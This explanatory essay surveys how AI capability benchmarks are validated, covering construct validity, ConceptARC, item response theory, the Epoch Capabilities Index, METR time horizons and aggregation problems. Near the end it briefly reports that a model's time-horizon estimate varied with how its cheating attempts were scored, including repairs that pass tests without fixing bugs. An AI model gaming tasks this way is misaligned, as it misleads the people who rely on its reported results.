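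The inferential account comes from Samuel Messick's 1989 work and from Kane, whose approach Freiesleben and Zezulka adapted. It concerns whether the evidence justifies what people conclude from a score and how they use it. A company that uses a reasoning benchmark to choose a model for legal work would need evidence that the scores indicate how well a model does legal work.

Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that a test measures a property only if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this account, a reasoning benchmark is valid only if models have some degree of reasoning ability and score higher because they have more of it.

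Freiesleben favours the network account for current research on language models. To show how it would work, he uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which many psychologists regard as the best-supported model of human abilities. The lowest of its three levels consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism. The middle level consists of broad capabilities, including reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The top level is a general factor, often interpreted as general intelligence, which represents the tendency of people who are good at one of these things to be good at the others.

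An evaluator who adopted this approach would first build a test for each narrow task, such as continuing a number sequence. One item might be 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, with 21 as the right answer. She would check that the items represent the task well and that another team's test of the same task gives similar results. If she wanted the score to stand for a practical skill, such as filling in tax forms, she would also check that it predicts that skill. An AI system's reasoning score would be a weighted average of its scores on the relevant tasks.

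Next, she would compare many models. The network predicts that reasoning scores rise with working-memory scores and are roughly unrelated to emotional-intelligence scores. If a model did extremely well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, as Freiesleben notes some studies suggest, either the tests would be poor or the network wouldn't fit language models. He would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature.

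Freiesleben thinks the causal account asks for too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute and not just behave as if it did. He also complains that the inferential account offers little help in working out what "reasoning" means. Kane himself accepts that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need the support of a network of relations to other terms. Borsboom objects that such relations are rarely enough to identify a psychological term. Freiesleben answers that evaluators can give a model as many tests as they like, while psychologists can't easily put the same people through dozens.

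A defender of the inferential account can reply that many decisions don't require a construct. If the company can test models on a sample of its own legal work, it doesn't need to know whether they reason. Salaudeen and colleagues made a similar point about the olympiad score. Freiesleben largely accepts this. He sees the accounts as complementary and expects the inferential one to become more useful as attention moves to the legal and ethical consequences of scores. His objection applies to claims that contain a word like "reasoning".

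A stronger argument for the causal account is that scores can fit the predicted pattern for the wrong reason. Suppose the training data for half the models in a comparison included the answers to both the reasoning test and the working-memory test. Those models score 90% on both tests, while the others score 60%. The two scores rise together, as the network predicts. If the emotional-intelligence test didn't leak, its scores may be unrelated to the other two, which the network also predicts.

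Freiesleben's procedure requires test items that are independent of the models, so he would tell the evaluator to look for leaks. But looking for leaks means investigating what causes the scores. He also concedes that a good fit with the network falls short of Borsboom's standard, and regards it as partial justification for using psychological terms. It seems possible to accept a weaker causal requirement, under which evaluators rule out the most likely rival causes of a high score but don't first have to prove that reasoning exists as a single thing inside a model.

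### Right answers for other reasons

Psychologists have long had to rule out rival causes. In 1904, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock and recognise playing cards, tapping out his answers with a hoof. His successes would have fitted a network of related mental abilities quite well. By 1907, the psychologist Oscar Pfungst had shown that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had learned to stop tapping when people's expressions changed.

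The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells this case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 lecture. She thinks AI evaluators should borrow methods from people who study infants and animals, and offers six principles. Evaluators should watch for their own tendency to see human traits in machines, test rival explanations with control experiments, and vary the test items. They should also investigate how a system gets its answers, separate competence from performance, and study failures, including experiments that don't support the original hypothesis.

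One study found that GPT-3 matched or beat people at analogy puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Mitchell and Martha Lewis later gave people and several GPT models the same kind of puzzle with a reordered alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. A single score on the original puzzles would have hidden this difference. Those models are now old, so the result is only weak evidence about current ones.

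In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), including Mitchell, applied several of these principles in a controlled test. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had to produce the new grid and state the rule in words.

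o3, at its medium reasoning setting, got 77.1% of the answers right when the grids were given as text, with numbers standing for colours. People, who saw pictures, got 73.0%. The researchers sorted the stated rules into three groups: those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that didn't fit. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. That rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

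Mitchell reports that the models stated the intended rule for about 70% of the puzzles they solved, and people for about 90%. Overall, o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles and people solved 73.0%. If the 70% holds for o3, it solved roughly 54% of the puzzles using the concept they were named after (0.771 × 0.70), compared with 66% for people (0.730 × 0.90).

With pictures, accuracy instead understated the models' ability. No model got more than 7% right without extra tools, and the best reached 29% when it could write and run programs. Yet Beger and colleagues found that a substantial share of the models' rules captured the intended idea. The models often failed at something else, such as working out the size of the grid.

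The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the text format gave the models number patterns that nobody looking at a picture could use. Beger and colleagues point out that an unintended rule isn't necessarily a mistake, since the examples allowed it. Using such a rule counts against a model only if the claim is about humanlike abstraction, which is usually what people want to claim from these puzzles.

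### Evidence from inside the model

A stated rule is also weak evidence of how a model got its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the model's grid in over 90% of the cases they examined. This shows that the two outputs agree, but not that one led to the other. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, could provide more direct evidence. Defenders of the causal account might hope it will find the real property their account requires.

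According to Freiesleben, researchers have so far mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge, or addition. He doesn't think this shows that a broad capability such as reasoning corresponds to anything inside a model. For addition, though, the causal account may already be within reach.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, examined the internal states of models working on puzzles of the same kind. They generated 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each concept, and an independent annotator identified the intended concept 96.75% of the time. In the models' internal states, however, puzzles that involved moving objects tended to cluster together, as did those that involved recolouring or removing them, even when they belonged to different concepts. A score on the "inside and outside" puzzles may therefore measure performance on a category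 that people recognise but the model doesn't use.

This is evidence of some general structure and counts against the idea that the models treat each puzzle as a separate trick. But clusters alone don't show that a model uses them to find its answers. To test this in models whose internal parameters are public, researchers can use the method recommended in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), which is to disable a component and see what changes. If a component were responsible for reasoning, disabling it should harm performance on reasoning tasks in many subjects and leave other tasks mostly intact. Outside researchers can't do this with closed commercial models, so they have to rely on behaviour.

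The behavioural results from Mondorf and colleagues also suggest that the models have learned some rules and not others. The best open model they tested got 63% of the answers right, but every model solved all ten test grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If each answer had an independent 63% chance of being right, the stricter figure would be only about 1%. A model seems to apply some rules reliably, while its success with many others depends on the particular grid.

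### Tests made for people

Many benchmarks use questions from exams and psychological tests, which have a long record of use with people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this record doesn't carry over to AI systems. They compare testing AI this way to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't indicate death as it might in a person.

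An exam can leave out abilities that its designers assume every test-taker has. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to how the model would handle larger numbers. Developers can also prepare a system in ways that no student could. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes how developers could work out the abstract solution to a type of intelligence-test question and write it into a program, much as one developer did for analogy puzzles in the 1960s.

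Psychologists have a formal condition for moving a test from one group to another, called measurement invariance. Let X be the answers to the test, ξ the level of the trait, g the group and F the probability distribution of the answers. The condition is

F(X given ξ and g) = F(X given ξ).

Two test-takers with the same level of the trait must have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. An algebra test made of English word problems violates this condition if two students are equally good at algebra but one reads English poorly.

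To check the condition, researchers often describe the answer to item i as

X_i = α_i + λ_i × ξ + ε_i,

where α_i is the item's baseline, λ_i is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and ε_i is noise. They then estimate α and λ separately for each group. If the groups share the λs but have different baselines, the items respond to the trait in the same way in both, but a difference between the groups' average scores may come from the baselines alone.

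Personality questionnaires are a clear example of a test that fails to measure what it is named after. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave three early models a questionnaire that over a million people had answered online. The models often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. The researchers measured this tendency to agree with opposite statements as the gap between a respondent's average on ordinary items and on reversed ones, after putting both on the same five-point scale. The average gap for people is close to zero. It was 0.6 for GPT-4, which is not significantly outside the human range, and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

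Average scores can hide a program's tendency to agree with every statement. A program that strongly agreed with everything would score 5 on every extraversion item and, after reverse scoring, 1 on every introversion item. With equal numbers of each, its average would be 3, which is close to the human average. Someone who compared only the averages would report a humanlike personality.

Using a second questionnaire, the same researchers found that the models' answers did not vary along the five dimensions that psychologists find in people. The answers had hardly varied at all until the researchers gave the models invented personas or fixed their first answer, so the result may partly reflect how the models played these roles. But later work found similar problems. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a study in which scores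 shifted by 5–20% between translations of the same item.

None of this proves that models lack stable traits. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes better results from measures designed for language models. One measure, based on the values expressed in free text, largely reproduced the circular pattern that a well-known theory of human values predicts.

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop using human tests on AI and develop new tests for it, while Freiesleben would start from a human theory of abilities. He argues that readers will understand "reasoning" in the human sense whatever the evaluator intended, so the technical definition should stay close to that sense. Both could be right, since he also expects this theory to change if models turn out to work differently from humans. In the meantime, an evaluator who borrows a human test can report the result as a score on that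 test.

### Starting from a theory of the capability

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that reporting any score assumes some theory of capability, and that evaluators should state which one. Reporting an average usually assumes classical test theory, in which the observed score is the true score plus random error that averages to zero and is unrelated to ability. This assumption is fairly reasonable for people, who make careless slips, but a model's errors often depend systematically on wording, settings and context.

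For a model, they therefore write the score on question i as

φ_i = θ_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε_i,

where θ_i is the model's true score on the question, s is the effect of its wording, r the effect of settings such as randomness, g the effect of the surrounding text, and ε_i random error. The dots stand for other influences. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time when the right option comes first and 50% of the time when it comes last. A benchmark that always lists the right option first will report 90%.

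Other theories describe capability as a set of skills. Working out 3 + 4 − 1 takes addition and subtraction, so a model that lacks either should fail unless it makes a lucky guess. Jo and Wilson applied several theories to the same answers from seven open models on eight tasks. Under one theory, poor film recommendations counted against a model's social reasoning. Under a theory that also included world knowledge, they could attribute many of these errors to missing knowledge, and the models' social-reasoning scores rose markedly.

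Jo and Wilson don't think one theory is best for everything. They ask evaluators to report what a higher score means, how the tasks relate to skills, which influences they held fixed, and whether the conclusion holds under another theory. They consider the objection that benchmarks are engineering tools meant to speed up development. They reply that quick tests are legitimate but still rely on assumptions, which cause problems when someone reuses the score for another purpose.

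In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) argues that evaluators should start with a theory of the capability and then judge the test against it. He worries that developers optimise systems for a benchmark until the field defines the capability as whatever the benchmark measures. His procedure has four steps: specify the claimed capability, identify the theory behind the claim, work out what a system would need under that theory, and check whether the test can distinguish such a system from one that succeeds by simpler means.

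Kalaitzidis applies this to a 2026 proposal for "autonomous learning" by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik. They suggest measuring how many trials a system needs to learn a new task, and how many hours of speech it needs to reach a child's level of language. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could do well on such measures because of its earlier training, without learning from feedback as it goes. He would interrupt the feedback and see whether learning gets worse, much as Pfungst hid the questioner's face from Hans.

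Kalaitzidis has audited a proposal on paper but has not yet shown that his criteria work better in practice. He says people should reject his framework if standard benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions just as well. The framework also applies only to claims about how a system does something. The claim that a model can find a proof, for example, is true even if the model finds it by simpler means.

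Both proposals use general questions to arrive at specific theories. Kalaitzidis says explicitly that his four steps apply to any capability whose theory has definite implications for how a system must work, but that the criteria they produced for autonomous learning apply only to that capability. For reasoning, he would test whether a system draws valid conclusions from unfamiliar combinations of premises.

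The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model is a better candidate for a general theory, since it covers many capabilities. But it describes how abilities relate in people, and researchers still have to show that they relate the same way in models. It also can't supply facts about a particular subject, such as which changes to a medical question should change the answer.

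## Placing all tasks on one scale

AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

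These correlations are the best empirical reason to think that one scale could work for every domain. If a model's rank in mathematics largely predicts its rank in law, its mathematics score is some evidence about its performance in law. Researchers can estimate a common scale from existing scores, unlike Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which nobody could compute.

### Ability and difficulty on one line

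Item response theory is a set of statistical methods for estimating the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. The chance depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so a model with ability 4 has a 73% chance at difficulty 3. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is for temperature in Celsius.

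*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes a fuller version with two more numbers for each question: how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, and the chance of guessing correctly. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The model with ability 1 would then get the question of difficulty 3 right 34% of the time (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.12), although its ability is unchanged.

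The method can compare models that took different tests, as long as a chain of shared tests connects them. Suppose test 1 has difficulty 0 and model A scores 73% on it, which puts A's ability at 1. A scores 27% on test 2, so test 2 has difficulty 2. Model B never took test 1 but scores 73% on test 2, so its ability is 3, and the equation predicts that B would score 95% on test 1.

That prediction assumes that ability is a single number and that higher ability always improves the chance of success. The more able of two models must then have a better chance on every question, which rules out one model being better than the other at mathematics but worse at medicine. The equation also assumes that each question is equally difficult for every model, which is a form of measurement invariance. If the answers to test 2 leaked to B but not to A, the test would be easier for B, and the chain would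 no longer support the prediction.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply this idea to whole benchmarks. They write the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is the logistic function from the first equation, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply scores rise with capability. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations.

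A single benchmark covers a narrow range of ability. GPT-2 was much more capable than its predecessor, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, and two strong models may both get nearly everything right on an easy test. Ho and colleagues linked easy and hard benchmarks to put models from several years on one scale. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a commonsense test, at 0, which gives the original GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

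On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single-number index accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. That figure somewhat overstates how well the index works, because Ho and colleagues had used the same scores to estimate it. As a harder test, they used the index to predict a measure from outside the dataset, the time horizon, which describes how long a task a model can handle. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and a median of 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

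Researchers outside Epoch have used the index too. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, relied on it for most of its hypotheses. When the audit used an index from the company Artificial Analysis instead, the effects for its first two hypotheses kept the same direction.

Some of the index's errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability number predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Ho and colleagues accept that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field. The index could therefore mislead a hospital looking for a model that only reads X-rays.

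Another problem is that equal steps on the index may not represent equal increases in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The logistic curve determines the size of each step on the index, and a different curve could stretch part of the scale while keeping every model in the same order.

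This affects claims about the speed of progress, but not claims about which model is ahead. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. This means the pace of progress nearly doubled only if a unit at the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a unit lower down. Time horizons showed a similar acceleration in 2024, which gives that conclusion some support, although measuring them on a logarithmic scale is also a choice.

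### Why scores might rise together

A strong correlation between benchmark scores doesn't show that models have one underlying ability. Among children aged 4 to 14, those with bigger feet know more words because they tend to be older. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* raises the same concern about its own figures. Models outperform those released years earlier on almost any task, so benchmarks that cover a long period show higher correlations, even if current models have different strengths.

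Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for further dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The first component captured about half of the variation and gave every major benchmark a positive weight. The second was borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at computer tasks that require many actions, but bad at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all Claude models.

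The post describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want every ability. The second component is weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding but its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics.

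The difference matters most for a domain that no developer has worked on. In the deep world, a high index value is good evidence of how well a model handles a rare disease or an obscure branch of law, but in the contingent world it is evidence only about the kinds of task that developers chose to work on. Epoch suggests testing models on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark to see whether their scores follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

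Model size is another possible common cause. Kearns studied 4,395 models from a public leaderboard, each scored on 19 multiple-choice tasks such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. A standard factor analysis, which looks for hidden quantities that could explain such correlations, found one factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. The analysis did not include size, but this factor rose with the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), and size accounted for about 47% of the variation in it. Kearns concludes that this general factor is best explained as a proxy for size.

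Kearns's other results make that conclusion less secure. After Kearns adjusted for size, the average correlation between tasks fell only to 0.48, so something else also makes scores rise together. When Kearns assumed a logistic relation between ability and score instead of a straight line, the dominant factor split into three, with 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance, even without size in the model. The apparent dominance of one factor may therefore depend as much on the assumed curve as on the treatment of size. Kearns's preferred model, which includes both the logistic curve and size, predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis with a lower average error than a rival method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

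A link between the general factor and model size wouldn't show that the factor is unreal, because being larger may give models more of some general ability, just as older children know more words. To separate general ability from size, researchers would need to compare models of the same size that differ in the supposed ability and check whether the differences carry over from one domain to another.

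### Giving every model the same preparation

Training data can also affect these comparisons. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of models may seem better than another only because its developers trained it more on tasks like those in the test. This can happen even when no answers have leaked into the training data, just as a student who has practised a hundred past papers has an advantage even if she has never seen the questions in this year's exam.

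Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, removed this advantage by training every model on the same examples before testing it. They did this separately for each of 24 benchmarks in areas such as language, science, mathematics and medicine. With 61 models from six families, this produced 1,464 trained versions. They then compared the resulting rankings with those from testing the models without this training.

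They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which depends on the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order. Without ties, that share is (1 + τ) / 2.

| | Models as they came | After identical training |
|---|---|---|
| Average τ between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Pairs of models in the same order | about 76% | about 88% |
| τ between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
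| Variance captured by the first component | 70% | 86% |

After the extra training, agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The third row of the table suggests that choosing a benchmark from the right domain is not enough. Before the extra training, the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, agreed hardly better than two benchmarks chosen at random. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement in agreement for the same pair, using a method that adapts each model during the test and needs no training examples.

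The extra training could have created the agreement instead of revealing it, by making all the models more alike. Zhang and colleagues tested this by measuring how well each model predicted ordinary text before the extra training. For models not previously trained to follow instructions, the ranking on this measure agreed well with their later benchmark rankings (τ = 0.78), which suggests the common order was already there. For models that had already been trained to follow instructions, the agreement was only 0.51.

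These results support a general scale of what Zhang and colleagues call potential, meaning how well a model does after it has been prepared for a task. A company that plans to train a model on its own documents needs to know the model's potential. But a patient who types her symptoms into a chatbot uses the model as it is, so the less consistent rankings of unprepared models are the relevant ones for her.

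The common factor after training again rises with the computation that went into a model, and the models spanned a 200-fold range in size, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Models that far apart would probably fall into roughly the same order on most tasks. The study therefore doesn't show whether a single factor would dominate among today's largest models, which are closer in ability. Many commercial developers also make it hard for outsiders to train their models, so independent researchers can't readily repeat the test on them.

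### Eighteen scales instead of one

A less ambitious proposal uses the same set of scales for all tasks but keeps them separate. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) call their version ADeLe in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. *Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

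Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics that rate how much a question demands of a test-taker, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven cover general capabilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds. Five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A question from a false-belief test might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities.

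GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and resolved their disagreements, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs. Fifteen language models then answered all the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, if none of the question's other demands is higher. For example, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences.

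A model's ability on this scale doesn't depend on which other models took the test. In ordinary item response theory, adding new models can change the estimated difficulty of the questions, and therefore every model's estimated ability. Here the rubrics fix the difficulty in advance. Adding more level-5 questions would lower Llama's percentage score but leave its ability roughly unchanged. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, the scales also help explain why researchers disagree about whether AI can reason, since some had used tests that require basic problem-solving and others tests that require advanced logic.

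Zhou and colleagues tested whether the 18 demands, plus a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, could predict which questions a model would get right. They scored the predictions with AUROC, which is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question that the model solved than to one that it failed. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Questions to predict | Using the demands | Using a trained language model | Using a summary of the words |
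|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Using the demands gave the greatest advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, where predictions are most useful. This is good evidence that some of what makes questions hard is the same across domains. But even there, the predictor got about one comparison in four wrong. It was better at estimating overall success rates, and on the left-out benchmarks its stated probabilities differed from the observed rates by about 4 percentage points on average.

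Predictions were worst for models that reason at length before answering, which have since become standard. On left-out benchmarks, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, which reasons this way, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, which doesn't. Zhou and colleagues think predictions get worse on unfamiliar material mainly because their questions covered too few of the possible combinations of demands. They also had few questions hard enough to challenge the strongest models, and they propose extending the scales to 10 for stronger systems. All the questions were text, few tested spatial reasoning, and only about 300 were useful for measuring understanding of other minds.

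The scales also omit some differences between domains. One scale covers knowledge of medicine, law, education, business, agriculture and most engineering. A model that has learned a great deal of law and little medicine would get a middling ability rating on this scale, too low for law and too high for medicine. In Norton's terms, "applied sciences" could be a category like wax.

Zhou and colleagues also regard levels on different scales as comparable, so that a 4 in logic would represent as much ability as a 4 in spatial reasoning. Their prediction tests support the order of levels within each scale but can't confirm that levels are comparable across scales. The predictor combines many yes-or-no checks, such as whether a question demands at least level 3 in logic, and it would work equally well if someone stretched one of the scales.

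### Human time as the unit

The research organisation METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. The equation relating task length to success comes from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of 2 hours, and each doubling of task length halves its odds of success. It would complete 67% of 1-hour tasks, 33% of 4-hour tasks and 20% of 8-hour tasks. A user who needs 80% reliability could rely on it only for tasks of up to half an hour.

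*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the trade-off between this measure and the Epoch index. Hours mean something outside the test, while an index value of 150 doesn't. But the Epoch index can include any benchmark with enough scores, whereas a horizon requires tasks with known human times. Ho and colleagues connect the two with the formula

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58),

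which gives about 4 minutes for the original GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5. The formula might seem to turn any index value into a statement about work, but it depends on METR's tasks, which come mainly from software.

The measure may not carry over to other domains, because what takes people a long time isn't always hard for models. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers by hand takes a person a long time, but a model that can run a program can do it in a moment. Finding the right button on a crowded screen takes a person a second, but a model with poor vision may fail. Zhou and colleagues note that ten easy sums take longer than one without requiring more skill with quantities. A two-hour task might consist of a hundred easy steps or one difficult idea, and a model may be much better at one than the other. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* lists two critiques of applying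 horizons outside software, including one that Kwa, who led the original study, wrote with Cheng.

Tasks in the same domain can differ too. Ho and colleagues found that SWE-bench Verified scores, which also concern software, predicted METR's horizons less accurately than guessing the average would. That is a reason not to assume that a two-hour horizon applies to all software work.

The result also depends on what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. The estimate was lowest when these attempts counted as failures and highest when they counted as successes. METR didn't consider these figures robust, and it had already warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

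Item response theory can't determine how to score cheating, because its equation is applied to attempts already marked as successes or failures. Someone who wants to hand a programming job to a model would count a repair that passes the tests without fixing the bug as a failure, while someone studying what the model might do to reach a goal could be more interested in how it got around the rules.

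### The weights inside a total

Any scale that merges domains has to give each domain a weight. If model A scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in medicine, and model B scores 65 and 70, which model ranks higher depends on those weights.

| Weight of medicine | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 70 | 67.5 |
| Three quarters | 60 | 68.75 |

Model A leads if medicine counts for less than five ninths of the total, and Model B leads if it counts for more. Changing the weight doesn't change how either model behaves, and further testing wouldn't reveal the correct weight, because that depends on what someone wants to use the model for.

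Even equal weights can favour some areas over others, depending on how people have divided up the tests. If someone splits the medical benchmark into separate tests of diagnosis and treatment, and each model scores the same on both halves as it did on the whole, an equal average of the three tests gives A 63.3 and B 68.3. B now leads, even though nobody decided that medicine was more important. Ho and colleagues point out that their own method has this weakness, since splitting a benchmark in two roughly doubles its influence. They also think their set of benchmarks leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so the index gives those areas unintended extra weight.

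One way to try to avoid weights is to average each model's rank across the tests, but adding other models can then change which of two models comes out ahead. Suppose A beats B in mathematics and law, and B beats A in medicine. A has the better average rank, 1.33 to 1.67. Then two more models, C and D, are added. B beats both of them on every test, but A beats them only in mathematics and law and comes last in medicine. A's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, with an average of 2, while B's are 2, 2 and 1, with an average of 1.67, so B is now ahead.

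The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, no rule can turn every possible set of voters' rankings into an overall ranking and also meet three conditions. If every voter prefers X to Y, the overall ranking must place X above Y. The overall order of X and Y must depend only on how voters rank those two. And no single voter may always decide the result. The same proof applies to benchmarks that rank models. Average rank breaks the second condition, as the example shows.

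Zhang and Hardt drew this analogy in a 2024 paper. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, a benchmark that combines tasks with diverse rankings is inherently sensitive to minor changes and can't give a stable overall order. The problem shrinks as the tasks agree more, and if they all rank the models in the same order, every reasonable rule for combining them gives that order. Correlations between benchmarks therefore matter here too. Even after the models had identical training, two benchmarks disagreed about the order of roughly 12% of pairs. Benchmarks are most likely to disagree about models that are close together, which are often the ones a buyer is choosing between.

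Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. Someone who adds up scores can avoid its limits, but only by deciding how many points in mathematics are worth one point in medicine. A hospital and a mathematics department have good reasons to weight the two subjects differently, and each could apply its own weights if evaluators published the separate scores along with the total.

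## Controlled trials with people

A hospital can weigh every benchmark correctly and still learn only how a model performs by itself. If patients will describe their own symptoms to the model and act on its replies, the hospital needs to know how well patients do with it. A doctor who knows which details matter may get good answers from a model that gives a worried parent bad ones.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. For one person, it is

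result with the system − result without the system.

Nobody can observe how the same person would do on the same task both with a model and without one. Once someone has used a model to diagnose their symptoms, they can't diagnose them for the first time again without it. A benchmark doesn't record how people do on their own.

In a randomized controlled trial, chance decides who gets the AI system. Differences between the people in each group, including ones nobody thought to measure, then tend to even out as the groups grow. The difference between the groups' average results estimates the average uplift, and its margin of error allows for imbalances that remain by chance. Comparing people who chose to use AI with people who didn't is a poor substitute, because those who chose it may be younger, sicker or better with computers.

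### Good advice that users didn't get or didn't take

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues report a 2024 trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant played a patient in one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no model. Participants in the control group, who got no model, could use whatever they normally would at home. They mostly used internet search or their own knowledge.

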